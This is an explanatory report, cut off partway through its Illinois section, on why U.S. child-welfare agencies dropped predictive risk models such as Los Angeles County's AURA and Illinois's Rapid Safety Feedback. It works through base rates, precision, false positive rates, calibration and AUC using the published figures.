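# Why U.S. agencies dropped privately built child-welfare risk models: error rates, secrecy, procurement and auditing

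## What do child-welfare risk models do, and how are their errors measured?

Child-protection agencies in the United States receive reports of suspected child abuse and neglect, decide which to investigate, and in the most serious cases ask a court to remove a child from home. Since about 2014, some agencies have tested or used predictive risk models to help with those decisions. These statistical models compute a risk score for a child or family from records the agency already holds. Some agencies bought a model from a private vendor, others commissioned one from a university, and Oregon's state agency built its own, but several agencies later dropped theirs.

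The two best-documented of the abandoned tools are AURA and Rapid Safety Feedback. Los Angeles County tested AURA, built by the software company SAS, on past records but never used it on live cases. Illinois used Rapid Safety Feedback, from the Florida organizations Eckerd and Mindshare, on families statewide. In both places, the public debate centered on error figures. To interpret those figures, readers need to know at what point a worker sees the score, what event the model predicts, and which of several different error rates the figures represent.

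### From the hotline to foster care

A referral is a report of suspected child abuse or neglect to an agency's hotline. Anyone can make one, but most come from people required by state law to report, such as teachers. A hotline worker either screens the referral in for investigation or screens it out, which closes the file without one. Workers may screen out a referral if it has too little information to follow up or describes something outside the state's legal definition of abuse or neglect, according to the Children's Bureau's *How the Child Welfare System Works* (2020), a federal factsheet.

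After the agency screens in a report, a caseworker responds within hours or days and may talk to the parents, the child, doctors or teachers. The caseworker then substantiates the allegation if they believe abuse or neglect occurred as state law defines it, and otherwise finds it unsubstantiated. Some places send lower-risk families to an "alternative response", in which the caseworker looks at what the family needs and makes no finding. If the agency thinks a child cannot be safe without a court's authority, it goes to juvenile court, where the judge can order services for the family or have the child removed to a relative or to foster care.

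Most cases drop out at each step. Agencies received about 4.365 million referrals in fiscal year 2024 and screened in 47.1 percent of them, down from 57.6 percent in 2017. They found 532,228 children to be victims, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a commentary on the government's annual data that is also the source of the referral figures. The Congressional Research Service's *Child Welfare* (2026) counts children rather than referrals. It reports that 7.7 million children had an allegation in fiscal year 2024 and 3.0 million had an investigation or other response. About 175,000 entered foster care in fiscal year 2025, roughly one for every 44 children with an allegation in fiscal year 2024.

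At the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, allegations of abuse or severe neglect go straight to investigation under state law. These made up 17 percent of the county's reports in 2015. For the rest, a screener and a supervisor decide together whether to investigate, sometimes after a short visit called a field screen. They screened out 52 percent of about 116,000 such referrals between April 2010 and May 2016, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017).

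The county's researchers also looked at outcomes for the children over the next two years. Of those screened out, 53 percent were referred again and 5 percent were placed outside the home. Of those screened in, 45 percent were referred again and 13 percent were placed outside the home. Children are usually removed after an investigation, so the decision to investigate may have caused some of the gap in placements, and the gap does not prove that the screeners chose well.

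### Where the scores come in

An agency can show its staff a risk score at almost any stage of a case. Allegheny County does so at the start. According to StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, its hotline screeners have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016, which estimates the chance that a child will be placed outside the home within two years and shows it as a number from 1 to 20. Oregon's tool was used at the same stage.

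Rapid Safety Feedback was used later, after the agency had received an allegation, to pick out the open cases that a reviewer should read again. New York City's child-welfare agency had a model for much the same purpose, which predicted substantiated physical or sexual abuse in the following 18 months. Wisconsin scored children who had gone home from care, to find those likely to return within a year. A few tools don't need a referral. Allegheny's Hello Baby program sorts newborns into three tiers to decide which parents to offer help, and a company called Predict-Align-Prevent maps risk by location. These examples come from *Family Surveillance by Algorithm*, a national survey by Samant, Horowitz and colleagues (2021) for the American Civil Liberties Union.

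The effect of an error depends on the stage at which the model is used. A wrong flag at the hotline may lead to an investigation that the family would otherwise have avoided. In a review of open cases, it mostly takes up a reviewer's time, unless there are so many wrong flags that the reviewer can't get to the correctly flagged cases.

Agencies also differ in what they show workers. *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (Teixeira and Boyas, 2017), a MITRE Corporation study for the federal health department, drew on interviews with twelve agencies, vendors and researchers. The models it describes typically produce a number between 0 and 100 or between 0 and 1. Some agencies displayed this number as a picture of a thermometer so that it would not look more precise than it was. One showed its caseworkers only a flag when the score passed a threshold, and some made screeners enter their own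 estimate before seeing the model's.

### Questionnaires, models and their builders

Most agencies that use a formal risk tool use an older kind. One widely used example is Structured Decision Making (SDM), a set of questionnaires that workers fill in and that sorts families into risk levels using fixed weights. Evident Change, formerly the National Council on Crime and Delinquency, owns SDM. Michael Nash, a retired judge who directed Los Angeles County's Office of Child Protection, described its two main parts in a memo to the county's elected supervisors. One questionnaire covers immediate danger to the child, and the other estimates how likely the family is to be referred again within 12 to 18 months, using questions on factors such as prior investigations, housing, domestic violence, drug use and criminal history.

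The memo *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making® and Predictive Analytics in Assessing Safety* (Nash, 2017) gives California validation figures for different risk levels. Within 18 months, agencies investigated 16.9 percent of the low-risk families again, and 49.4 percent of the very-high-risk families. They removed a child from 1.5 percent of the low-risk families and 13.4 percent of the very-high-risk families. The levels do separate families, since the removal rate was about nine times as high in the very-high-risk group, but more than 86 percent of the families in that group had no child removed during that period.

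The main difference between a predictive risk model and SDM is that the model draws on stored records, sometimes hundreds of items per family, instead of a form that someone has to fill in. Los Angeles caseworkers told Nash that they often completed SDM after the fact, to document a decision they had already made. A predictive model avoids that problem but inherits any errors in the database. Secrecy does not clearly distinguish the two, since Nash recorded complaints that SDM was itself a "black box" because its owner did not disclose how it weighted the answers. Samant and colleagues left SDM out of their survey because they considered it to rest mainly on clinical judgment and policy, though they acknowledged that it too is an algorithm. They counted 34 states and the District of Columbia using it in 2021.

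Every agency that Teixeira and Boyas interviewed had hired outsiders to build at least the first version of its predictive model. Half used for-profit companies and half used nonprofit or academic partners. The agencies that hired companies could see less of the work and felt less ownership of the result. Private developers include for-profit companies, such as SAS, and nonprofits, such as Eckerd, whose partner Mindshare was a for-profit business. A team led from Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand built Allegheny's tool, and the University of Illinois built Wisconsin's. Oregon's agency developed its own, taking its basic procedure from Allegheny. A proprietary model is one whose design the vendor owns and may keep secret from the agency and the public, and either a company or a nonprofit can sell one.

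### Counting the errors

A child-welfare risk model's errors are measured against its target outcome, the event its builders train it to predict, such as a child's death, severe injury or placement in foster care. The target is often a stand-in for what people care about. Agencies decide on removals, so a model that predicts removal is partly predicting the agency's own decisions. Substantiation is no better as a target. Child Welfare Monitor cites research in which a hotline report alone predicted later reports almost as well as a substantiated one did. If someone hurts a child and nobody finds out, the records will show no harm, and a low score for that child will count as correct.

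Suppose a hotline scores 1,000 referrals, each about one child, and flags those above some threshold. Two years later, the agency looks up which children went into foster care. The numbers are invented, but the share of children placed there is close to Allegheny's actual 9 percent.

| | Placed in foster care | Not placed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 810 | 840 |
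| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all scored cases in which the target outcome occurs. If it occurs in 100 of 1,000 cases, the base rate is 10 percent. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the outcome that the tool flagged. If the tool flagged 70 of those 100 cases and missed the other 30, its sensitivity is 70 percent.

Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases in which the outcome occurred. Here that is 70 of 160, or about 44 percent. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged cases in which the outcome did not occur, here 90 of 160, or about 56 percent. It always equals one minus precision. The false positive rate is the share of all cases without the outcome that the tool flagged, here 90 of 900, or 10 percent.

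The last two measures are easy to confuse. Both count the same 90 children but divide by different totals, so someone could accurately describe this tool as having either "10 percent false positives" or "56 percent false positives." The false positive rate matters to a parent whose child would never have gone into care, because it is the family's chance of being flagged by mistake. A worker reviewing a flagged file needs the precision. The counts that Los Angeles County published for AURA give a false discovery rate of about 96 percent, but they are not enough to calculate a false positive rate.

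Overall accuracy is of little help in judging such a tool. The invented tool classifies 880 of 1,000 referrals correctly, while a tool that never flagged anybody would get 900 right.

### Why rare outcomes produce so many false alarms

Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the tool. Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false positive rate. Then:

precision = (*s* × *b*) ÷ (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

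The numerator is the share of all cases that the tool flags correctly, and the denominator adds the share that it flags wrongly. For the table above, that is 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.09), or 44 percent. The rows below keep sensitivity at 70 percent and the false positive rate at 10 percent while the outcome becomes rarer. The first row uses the share of Allegheny children who were referred again within two years.

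| Base rate | Children with the outcome, per 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 4,900 | 3,430 | 510 | 87% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 700 | 900 | 44% |
| 1% | 100 | 70 | 990 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 7 | 999 | 0.7% |

The tool performs as well in the last row as in the first, flagging seven in ten of the children with the outcome and leaving nine in ten of the others unflagged. But in the last row the others are so numerous that the tenth who are wrongly flagged far outnumber the children who are correctly flagged.

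A flag multiplies the odds of the outcome by the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate (*s* ÷ *f*), which here is 7, whatever the base rate. Odds of 1 to 9 become 7 to 9, and odds of 1 to 999 become 7 to 999. For a flag to be right half the time at a base rate of one in a thousand, the multiplier would have to be 999. With sensitivity at 70 percent, that requires a false positive rate of about 0.07 percent, which a model predicting human behavior from administrative records is very unlikely to achieve.

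The table is an illustration, not a forecast for any particular tool, because a real model's sensitivity and false positive rate will change when its builders choose a different target. An agency can also raise the threshold. It will then flag fewer families and usually be right about a larger share of them, but it will miss more of the children it was looking for. A flag can be useful even when precision is low. In the bottom row, a flagged child is still about seven times as likely as the average child to have the outcome, which may justify a second look at a file but is a poor reason to take a child away.

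The arithmetic is worst for models that predict deaths and severe injuries. Teixeira and Boyas found that agencies usually turned to this kind of prediction after a tragedy in the news, which makes them more likely to choose the rarest outcome to predict. Some of their interviewees agreed that a child's death was the worst thing that could happen on their watch but still thought prediction might be better suited to more common problems.

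### Calibration and AUC

The measures so far treat the tool's output as a yes or a no. Two more apply to the scores themselves.

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 90 percent of cases scored at 90 percent have the outcome. Calibration matters whenever a worker reads a score as a probability. This became contentious in Illinois, where Eckerd Connects maintained that its scores showed how closely a child matched past cases and were never a forecast of death or injury. Calibration is the wrong test for a score that only ranks cases, but the screen should not show such a score as a percentage.

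The AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well a tool ranks cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The invented tool has only two scores, flagged and not flagged. Pairing each of the 100 placed children with each of the 900 others gives 90,000 pairs. In 56,700 of them (70 × 810), the placed child is flagged and the other is not. In another 30,600, both children have the same score. Adding half of these ties to 56,700 gives 72,000, and dividing by 90,000 gives an AUC of 0.80.

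A model can have a good AUC and bad calibration. Halving every probability in a well-calibrated model would leave the order of the cases and the AUC unchanged, but the stated risks would all be wrong. A model can also be perfectly calibrated and useless, as it would be if it gave every child in the example a 10 percent risk. The AUC also doesn't measure how many flags will be false. It is 0.80 in every row of the base-rate table, including the one where 999 of 1,006 flags are false. An agency that gets only an AUC from a vendor therefore knows very little about the workload it is about to take on.

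### The tools that agencies dropped

Samant and colleagues found that by September 2021, agencies in at least 26 states and the District of Columbia had considered a predictive tool, and agencies in at least 11 states were using one. Most of the table below comes from their survey, which also lists places that had stopped using such tools. The Los Angeles entry follows Nash. The reason for Illinois is what its director told the *Chicago Tribune*, as the Associated Press (2017) reported, and the reason for Oregon comes from the agency's spokesman in Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services Ends Its Use of Child Abuse Risk* (2022).

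Los Angeles is a county. In Illinois and Oregon, a state agency made the decision. Oregon's tool was not private, because the agency built and owned it. In Oklahoma, a state agency ran a pilot in a single county. The last column lists the reasons officials gave, if any, which may not be the full explanation.

| Agency | Level of government | Developer | Scored live cases? | Stopped | Stated reason |
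|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County (AURA) | County | SAS, a company | No, past records only | Pilot ended 2014; county confirmed in 2017 that it had dropped the project | Too many false positives; opaque design |
| Illinois (Rapid Safety Feedback) | State | Eckerd, a nonprofit, with Mindshare, a company | Yes | 2017 | It "didn't seem to be predicting much" |
| Alaska (Rapid Safety Feedback) | State | Eckerd | Unclear | 2018 | Trouble putting it into practice; questionable results |
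| Louisiana (Rapid Safety Feedback) | State | Eckerd | Yes | 2019 | None found; the state reported that 13 percent of reviews led to a further investigation |
| Ohio (Rapid Safety Feedback) | State | Eckerd | Soft launch in 2018 | By 2021 | State preferred to review a wider range of cases |
| Oklahoma (Rapid Safety Feedback) | State agency, pilot in Oklahoma County | Eckerd | Pilot from about 2016 | By 2021 | None found |
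| Wisconsin (re-entry model) | State | University of Illinois | Yes | 2019 | Federal project that paid for it ended |
| Oregon (Safety at Screening Tool) | State | The agency itself | Yes, from 2018 | 2022 | Score did not fit the state's new SDM process |

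## Why did Los Angeles County drop AURA?

When Los Angeles County confirmed in May 2017 that it had dropped AURA, Judge Nash said that the model raised too many false alarms and that nobody at the county could see how it turned its inputs into scores. Neither problem was new. SAS had delivered the test results in October 2014, and nine months later the county's child-protection agency was still planning to buy a tool of this kind. The 95 percent figure that made the project notorious is real, but it was mislabeled as a "false positive rate".

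### How SAS built and tested the model

The county's Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS) runs the largest child-welfare system in the country. Its hotline took about 220,000 calls in 2014 and sent someone to investigate 35 percent of them, a hotline manager told The Chronicle of Social Change, a child-welfare news site now called The Imprint. DCFS began work on AURA, short for Approach to Understanding Risk Assessment, as early as 2008, according to the Chronicle's *How can big data help improve child maltreatment response and prevention?* It hired SAS in 2013. In April 2014 a county reform commission urged DCFS to adopt Eckerd's Rapid Safety Feedback immediately, but DCFS continued with AURA.

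The fullest account of SAS's work comes from a July 2015 article in The Chronicle of Social Change, which drew on the company's final slides, dated October 14, 2014. SAS's statisticians listed the child deaths, near-deaths and "critical incidents", such as severe injuries, that occurred in 2011 and 2012, then searched the six months before each one for referrals about the same children and families. They used the records behind those referrals to build a formula that scored each case from 1 to 1,000, with higher numbers for higher risk. The records covered earlier referrals, contact with the police, mental health, and drug and alcohol abuse.

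In The Chronicle of Social Change, Marie Cohen, a former caseworker in Washington, D.C., who wrote several columns supporting AURA, listed the strongest predictors: another referral in the previous six months, a parent's history of narcotics treatment, the child's young age, and earlier allegations that the agency had substantiated.

SAS then scored referrals from 2013 and checked which ones preceded a severe event within six months. Cohen pointed out, in a column that Social Justice Solutions republished, that SAS had not used the 2013 data to build the formula. That made the test fairer, because a model nearly always does better on the cases used to build it. The test was entirely retrospective, but some publicity gave the opposite impression. Smart Cities Council, an industry group with SAS as a lead partner, wrote that the county was already concentrating its resources on the children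 its analytics picked out.

If AURA had gone live, caseworkers would have seen the score when they received a new investigation, along with county records on the family's mental health, public health and probation history. Francesca LeRúe, who ran DCFS's risk management division, said a high score could lead to more services for a family but could not justify removing a child.

A different predictive tool, easily confused with AURA, did reach live cases in Los Angeles County during these years. From late 2012 to 2014, four DCFS offices piloted a risk assessment from the nonprofit that then owned SDM. Staff used it to find youths in the child-welfare system who were likely to be arrested, so that they could offer them counseling and mentoring. The nonprofit's own evaluation found that the offices had run the pilot inconsistently, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This L.A. County program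 may have kept some at-risk youths*. Within six months, police had arrested 9 percent of the flagged youths who got no extra help, 7 percent of a group in which some got help, and none of a group for whom staff carried out the program more fully.

### What the test found

SAS reported that a cut-off score of 900 would have flagged about 11 referrals a day for "special treatment", or roughly 4,000 over the year. In 171 of these, a severe event followed within six months. SAS said these made up 76 percent of all severe events. It also said that using the tool in 2013 would have brought "a significant reduction in the number of tragic outcomes". The test could not support this claim, because it measured only whether AURA could identify the referrals that preceded severe events, and a reduction would also require the special treatment to work.

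If 171 is 76 percent of the total, there were about 225 severe events, and AURA missed about 54 of them. Armand Montiel, DCFS's spokesman, put the number of false alarms at 3,829. Since 171 and 3,829 add up to exactly 4,000, and SAS gave only an approximate total, Montiel probably subtracted 171 from a rounded number. The 3,829 is therefore a rough figure, although nearly every later account of AURA repeats it to the last digit.

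These counts give a precision of 171 out of 4,000, or 4.3 percent. Calculating a false positive rate also requires the number of referrals that AURA scored but did not flag. The published accounts don't include that number, but Cohen wrote in *Supervisors Are Right to Push L.A. County on Replacing SDM* (The Chronicle of Social Change) that the 171 events were in the top 10 percent of referrals, counting only families with at least one earlier referral. If 4,000 referrals were a tenth of the total, SAS scored about 40,000.

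A total of 40,000 referrals is consistent with another of Cohen's figures. Cohen reported that the top 1 percent of referrals contained 57 percent of the severe events, and that about 30 percent of the referrals in that group had one. With 40,000 referrals, the top 1 percent is 400 referrals, and 57 percent of 225 events is 128. Dividing 128 by 400 gives 32 percent, close to the figure Cohen reported. If SAS had instead scored all of the roughly 77,000 referrals that DCFS investigates in a year, the result would be 17 percent. The 40,000 total is also plausible given the hotline's volume, since it would mean that about half of the investigated families had an earlier referral.

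On that assumption, the whole test looks like this.

| | Severe event within six months | No severe event recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 171 | 3,829 | 4,000 |
| Not flagged | 54 | 35,946 | 36,000 |
| Total | 225 | 39,775 | 40,000 |

About 0.6 percent of all referrals preceded a severe event, and a flagged referral was between seven and eight times as likely as the average one to do so. AURA also flagged 3,829 of the 39,775 referrals that did not precede a severe event, a false positive rate of just under 10 percent.

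KPCC's *Can an algorithm predict child abuse?*, a public radio report, gives the cut-off for the highest-risk group as 800 instead of 900, but with the same 76 percent. Both cut-offs can be right for the same set of scores only if no severe event fell between 800 and 900. It is unclear whether 171 is a number of children, because SAS counted referrals, and several referrals can concern one child.

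DCFS officials gave other figures that are hard to reconcile with the 2013 test. Philip Browning, the agency's director, told a university class in 2015 that AURA had rated 11,000 of 36,000 cases as high risk, or 31 percent rather than a tenth. Jennie Feria, who led the project, said that a retest on data from the first half of 2014 had shown an "85 percent correlation rate", which is not a standard measure. Neither gave enough detail to show how these figures relate to the others.

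### The "95 percent false positive rate"

In 2015, Montiel accurately described the false alarms, saying that no critical event followed 95.6 percent of flags. The exact figure is 95.7 percent. This is a false discovery rate, not a false positive rate.

The label changed two years later, when Richard Wexler broke the news of AURA's end in *Los Angeles County quietly drops its first child welfare predictive analytics experiment* (2017). Wexler directs the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR), an advocacy group that opposes needlessly removing children from their families. A subheading in the NCCPR post referred to "a 95 percent false positive rate", and the phrase spread. Carnegie UK's *Automating Public Services* (2024), a study of canceled government systems, repeats it.

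A real false positive rate of 95 percent would mean that AURA had flagged 95 percent of the referrals that were not followed by a severe event. That would be nearly 38,000 referrals, or more than 100 a day instead of 11. If SAS scored 40,000 referrals, the false positive rate was about 10 percent, and no plausible total brings it near 95 percent. The rate would have been 5 percent if SAS had scored 77,000 referrals, and under 2 percent if it had scored all 220,000 calls.

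The false discovery rate is also a poor measure of how good the model was. Even if the model had ranked all 225 severe events at the top, the rate would have been 94 percent if the county still flagged 4,000 referrals, because 3,775 of them would have been false alarms. Almost all of AURA's "95 percent" therefore came from the rarity of the outcome and the decision to flag so many cases, while the model's mistakes added little more than one percentage point.

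DCFS officials misdescribed the results in the opposite direction. LeRúe told KPCC that AURA had accurately identified the most serious cases 76 percent of the time. That figure was AURA's sensitivity, the share of serious cases that it flagged. Only about one in 23 flagged referrals was followed by serious abuse, but most listeners would conclude from LeRúe's statement that three in four were. AURA's overall accuracy was about 90 percent, compared with 99.4 percent for a tool that never flagged anyone.

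### Were the other flagged children safe?

In the memo announcing AURA's end, Nash described the 3,829 false positives as children with high scores "who were not at risk for a negative outcome". SAS's test couldn't establish that, because it checked only for deaths, near-deaths and critical incidents within six months. A parent could have beaten a child during that time without causing an injury that counted, or caused one in the seventh month. Cohen wrote that some of the high-scoring families did have a critical incident outside the six months. DCFS was also handling these referrals at the time, and its caseworkers may have prevented the predicted harm in some cases. Nor does the lack of harm show that a child wasn't at risk, since most children who face a 4 percent risk will come through unhurt.

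Others made similar mistakes. USC News' *Can we use big data to fight child abuse?* called the nearly 4,000 flagged cases "unfounded", which describes an investigator's conclusion about an allegation. AURA did not predict those conclusions, which are an unreliable guide to danger. Nash's staff looked at 1,225 referrals from 2012 to 2016 that ended in a critical incident, a near-fatality or a death. They found that 167 deaths followed allegations that DCFS had not substantiated, compared with 99 that followed substantiated allegations. Wexler wrote that AURA had flagged "a staggering number of innocent families", but SAS had not measured whether the families were innocent either.

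Cohen objected to the term "false positives," arguing that it doesn't fit a child who suffers abuse and survives. Such a child is a false positive for a model that predicts deaths and severe injuries. Cohen's underlying point is sound, since the child may well have needed help, but it is unclear how many of the 3,829 were in that position. DCFS could have found out from its own records by counting how many of the flagged children later had a substantiated report or entered foster care. Neither side had that count, so Nash and Wexler could treat the whole group as safe, and Cohen could suggest that many were in danger.

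### The 2015 forum and the fear of profiling

On July 22, 2015, the county's new Office of Child Protection, which Nash later directed, held a public forum on predictive models at the University of Southern California. Its interim director, Fesia Davenport, expected an uncomfortable conversation because of how such models might affect Black families, whose children were already overrepresented in foster care. A week earlier, the Los Angeles County Community Child Welfare Coalition, an alliance of 50 service providers, had emailed the office ten objections. One was that officials could use the scores and maps to justify existing racial disparities.

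Much of the argument at the forum was about poverty. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, a USC researcher on the panel, had found four facts about a birth that were associated with later abuse reports: no father on the birth certificate, public health insurance, a mother who had not finished high school, and a teenage mother. People in the audience asked whether this simply described being poor, according to The Chronicle of Social Change's *'Uncomfortable', 'Courageous' Discussion on Data and Analytics for Child Protection in L.A.* These were not the predictors that Cohen listed for AURA, but AURA was open to a similar objection because poor families leave more traces in public records. Erin Dalton, an official in Allegheny County, told the reporter Holden Slattery that people with private insurance who live far from their neighbors are less likely to build up a public history of child abuse.

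Matt Harris, one of the coalition's leaders, asked whether a parent's recovery from addiction would count for as much as the addiction had. Feria replied that a sophisticated model should account for a family's current situation, but conceded that administrative data would always have limits and that the decision would come down to a worker's judgment. AURA's known predictors support Harris's worry. A history of narcotics treatment raised the score, although treatment is also how many parents recover. The increase is statistically justified if parents with that history do have more severe events on average, but a parent who has been sober for years would still get a higher score because of it.

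Zev Yaroslavsky, a former county supervisor, told The Chronicle of Social Change that intervening in a family where there is no problem, because there might be one, "runs against American values". No improvement in the model could meet that objection. An aide to Don Knabe, another supervisor, said Knabe had wanted something like AURA, but concerns about civil liberties and profiling had slowed the county down.

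Putnam-Hornstein answered that caseworkers have biases too and that a good model should reduce them. In The Imprint's *CNBC Covers Predictive Analytics in Child Abuse Prevention*, the forum's moderator later recalled Putnam-Hornstein's point that a low score could make an investigator reconsider a family that had looked dangerous at first. Putnam-Hornstein also warned against models that learn to predict the agency's own decisions, such as removals. AURA was less exposed to this problem than most models because it predicted deaths and severe injuries, which the agency does not decide. Its inputs were more exposed because they included earlier referrals, which depend on who gets reported. The accounts of the SAS test do not break down the flags or the errors by race, so neither side of the profiling argument could use them to support its claims.

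### A useful ranking or an unworkable alarm?

Nash objected that the false positives could overwhelm a system unable to respond to so many. Cohen considered the same test a "spectacular success". Both focused mainly on the 4,000 referrals above the cut-off, which combine two very different groups. The table below divides the 40,000 referrals by score. It applies Cohen's percentages to the estimated total of 225 events, so the numbers are approximate.

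| Referrals, ranked by score | Number of referrals | Severe events | Share with a severe event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 400 | 128 | 32% |
| Next 9% | 3,600 | 43 | 1.2% |
| Next 10% | 4,000 | 16 | 0.4% |
| Bottom 80% | 32,000 | 38 | 0.1% |

At a higher cut-off, AURA would have flagged about one referral a day. Nearly a third of those flags would have been correct, and they would still have caught more than half of the severe events. Lowering the cut-off to the top tenth would have added ten referrals a day, of which only one in 84 preceded a severe event. The county could have asked for the higher cut-off, but the published debate was almost entirely about the lower one.

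Even 11 flags a day would not necessarily have overwhelmed DCFS, which was starting about 210 investigations a day, but that depends on what "special treatment" meant. If a supervisor spent two hours rereading each flagged file, that would take 8,000 hours a year, or about four full-time jobs. Sending a second caseworker on every flagged visit, which Cohen suggested as one option, would take more work, and providing months of intensive services to 4,000 families would take far more still. Nash did not specify which response the county had in mind. If Browning's figure of 11,000 high-risk cases out of 36,000 was closer to how DCFS would have used AURA, the worry about overload was much more reasonable.

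There are also reasons to doubt the figures for the top 1 percent. They are very good for a model that predicts rare violence from administrative records. Plotting Cohen's figures and joining the points with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.88. If 2011 and 2012 were like 2013, SAS had only about 450 severe events to build the model from. The way SAS counted may also have made the model look more accurate than it was. A recent earlier referral was among the strongest predictors, and a family with three referrals in the months before one injury could have counted as three correct flags. SAS was testing its own product, and KPCC reported that DCFS still had to validate the results of the next round, on 2014 data, before any pilot on live cases. That pilot never took place.

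Whether AURA's scores would have stigmatized families depends more on how caseworkers respond to a high score than on the tool's error rates. Wexler, who opposes predictive analytics in child welfare, predicted in *LA County Nixes Alarmingly Unreliable "Predictive Analytics" Foster Care Scheme* that any limits on the use of scores would vanish the first time a child with a high score died, and that caseworkers would then remove children to avoid blame.

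Eleven-year-old Yonatan Aguilar died in August 2016, weighing 34 pounds. SDM had rated the risk in his family as high four times between 2009 and 2012, and each time DCFS closed the investigation without opening a case. Nash found that DCFS routinely did this with families rated high risk. Among the referrals with bad outcomes that his staff reviewed, 167 children had a high or very high SDM rating and an allegation that DCFS had not substantiated, and DCFS opened a case for five of them.

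The county's response to the death fits Wexler's prediction better. The supervisors' motion questioned whether caseworkers should be able to override SDM's results. Nash then recommended that DCFS change its policy so that a high score could lead to an open case even when an investigator had found the allegation unfounded. Nash wanted this to connect families with voluntary services, not to remove children. Still, a single death had made the county want its scores to have more influence. With a precision of 4.3 percent, AURA would have needed a rule against using its flags to justify removals that was firm enough to withstand that kind of pressure.

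### How the project ended

After the forum, DCFS intended to ask for competing bids, which Feria expected to take about two years. SAS would have had to bid against other vendors, and the county's elected supervisors would have voted on the winner. Meanwhile, county lawyers were trying to determine whether caseworkers could legally see a parent's mental health or hospital records. LeRúe told KPCC that if caseworkers could not, DCFS might show them only the score. They would then have had no way to see what the score was based on. According to Cohen, progress stalled after the forum.

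Yonatan Aguilar's death revived the subject. On September 20, 2016, the supervisors voted unanimously for a study of SDM and its alternatives, and Mark Ridley-Thomas, who co-wrote the motion, complained that the county was not where it ought to be on predictive analytics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. County supervisors call for study of child risk assessment tool* (2016). The draft motion asked for an examination of "the success of Project Aura", The Chronicle of Social Change reported. The supervisors wanted an answer within 60 days, but Nash's memo came on May 4, 2017, more than seven months after the vote. Nash covered AURA in one paragraph on the tenth page, and wrote at the end of it that DCFS was "no longer pursuing" the project. Nash did not say when that decision was made or who made it.

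Neither secrecy nor false alarms, the two faults Nash listed, can explain the decision alone. In the same memo, Nash passed on the complaint about secrecy in SDM too but still recommended keeping it, and at the end of 2017 the supervisors voted to do so through 2020, according to The Chronicle of Social Change (2017). DCFS had known about AURA's false alarms since 2014 and kept planning to buy a model. But unlike SDM, which was already part of every caseworker's routine, AURA was a finished experiment with unresolved legal questions and organized opposition, so someone in county government would have had to argue for it in public for it to go ahead.

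By 2017 DCFS had also joined a state project in which Putnam-Hornstein's research group at USC was to build an alternative to AURA with a published design. Nash called this model a "glass box". Wexler thought the county more likely dropped AURA because of this alternative than because of the false positives. The order of events supports that view, though no county official confirmed it. Nash advised DCFS to keep exploring predictive models once it had standards for using them, and the county later developed another model, described in DCFS's *Risk Stratification Methodology Report* (2022).

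## Why did Illinois drop Rapid Safety Feedback?

Rapid Safety Feedback, unlike AURA, scored families while their cases were still open. Illinois's Department of Children and Family Services began using it in May 2016. In December 2017 the department's director, Beverly Walker, ended the program, saying it had not identified the children who came to serious harm. Caseworkers had also received alerts giving thousands of other children a 90 percent or greater chance of death or severe injury. Those percentages were not real probabilities, and they were based on state records full of errors.

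### How the scores reached caseworkers

Eckerd, which first developed the tool in Florida, built the model by searching closed abuse cases for facts that often preceded death or serious injury. According to Gizmodo's *Illinois Scraps Child Abuse Prediction Software for Not 'Predicting Much'*, these could include a parent's criminal or drug history and whether the child lived with one parent or two. After someone reported a child to the hotline, the software searched the department's electronic files and scored the child from 1 to 100. Staff saw this score as the probability that the child would die or be seriously injured within two years.

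The Illinois Department of Children and Family Services' *2018 Child Abuse and Neglect Prevention Plan* (2018) says the program was for children whom the department had investigated before. Reviewers were to check the investigations with the highest probability of serious harm or death against nine "critical practices". The plan, dated October 2018, still describes these reviews as current, although Walker had ended the program ten months earlier, so the department probably copied the passage from an earlier year.

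*Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children*, an article on the news site Route Fifty, reports that alerts also went to front-line caseworkers who had no training in the system. Some families still had these scores when they entered "intact family services", in which a worker visits and helps a family whose children stay at home. The department paid private agencies to handle many of these cases, and the agencies' contracts did not let them refuse any.

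Denise Kane, the inspector general of Illinois DCFS, described the result in her office's 2018 *Report to the Governor and the General Assembly*. Some cases reached the private agencies rated as having a "99% probability" that the child would die or be seriously injured within 24 months. The department added no money for these families, and after the first month its contract paid for only one visit a month. The workers making those visits earned about $16 to $17 an hour. Kane thought that such ratings, "statistically significant or not", should have led someone to ask whether the case belonged in court.

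Department managers could not justify one visit a month if they believed the 99 percent figure, and they should have taken it off the file if they didn't.

### Testing the percentages

The Chicago Tribune found that the software had given more than 4,100 children a probability of 90 percent or higher, including 369 it rated at 100 percent. Eckerd did not dispute either number.

If the scores were calibrated, at least 90 percent of the 4,100 children scored at 90 or above, or 3,690, would have died or suffered a severe injury within two years. The minimum rises to about 3,727 because all 369 children scored at 100 percent would have been harmed. The Tribune counted children while Eckerd's reply counted cases, so the minimum would be lower if some children appeared more than once.

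Illinois recorded far fewer deaths than that. A University of Illinois study, *An Analysis of Child Deaths and Intact Family Services* (Nieto, Wakita and colleagues, 2018), counted every death in the state that the department investigated as possible abuse or neglect. The inspector general counted deaths from any cause among children whose families had been involved with the department in the previous year.

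| Deaths | Fiscal year 2016 | Fiscal year 2017 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated as possible abuse or neglect, statewide | 258 | 248 | 506 |
| Department found abuse or neglect, statewide | 78 | 75 | 153 |
| Any cause, family recently involved with the department | 100 | 108 | 208 |

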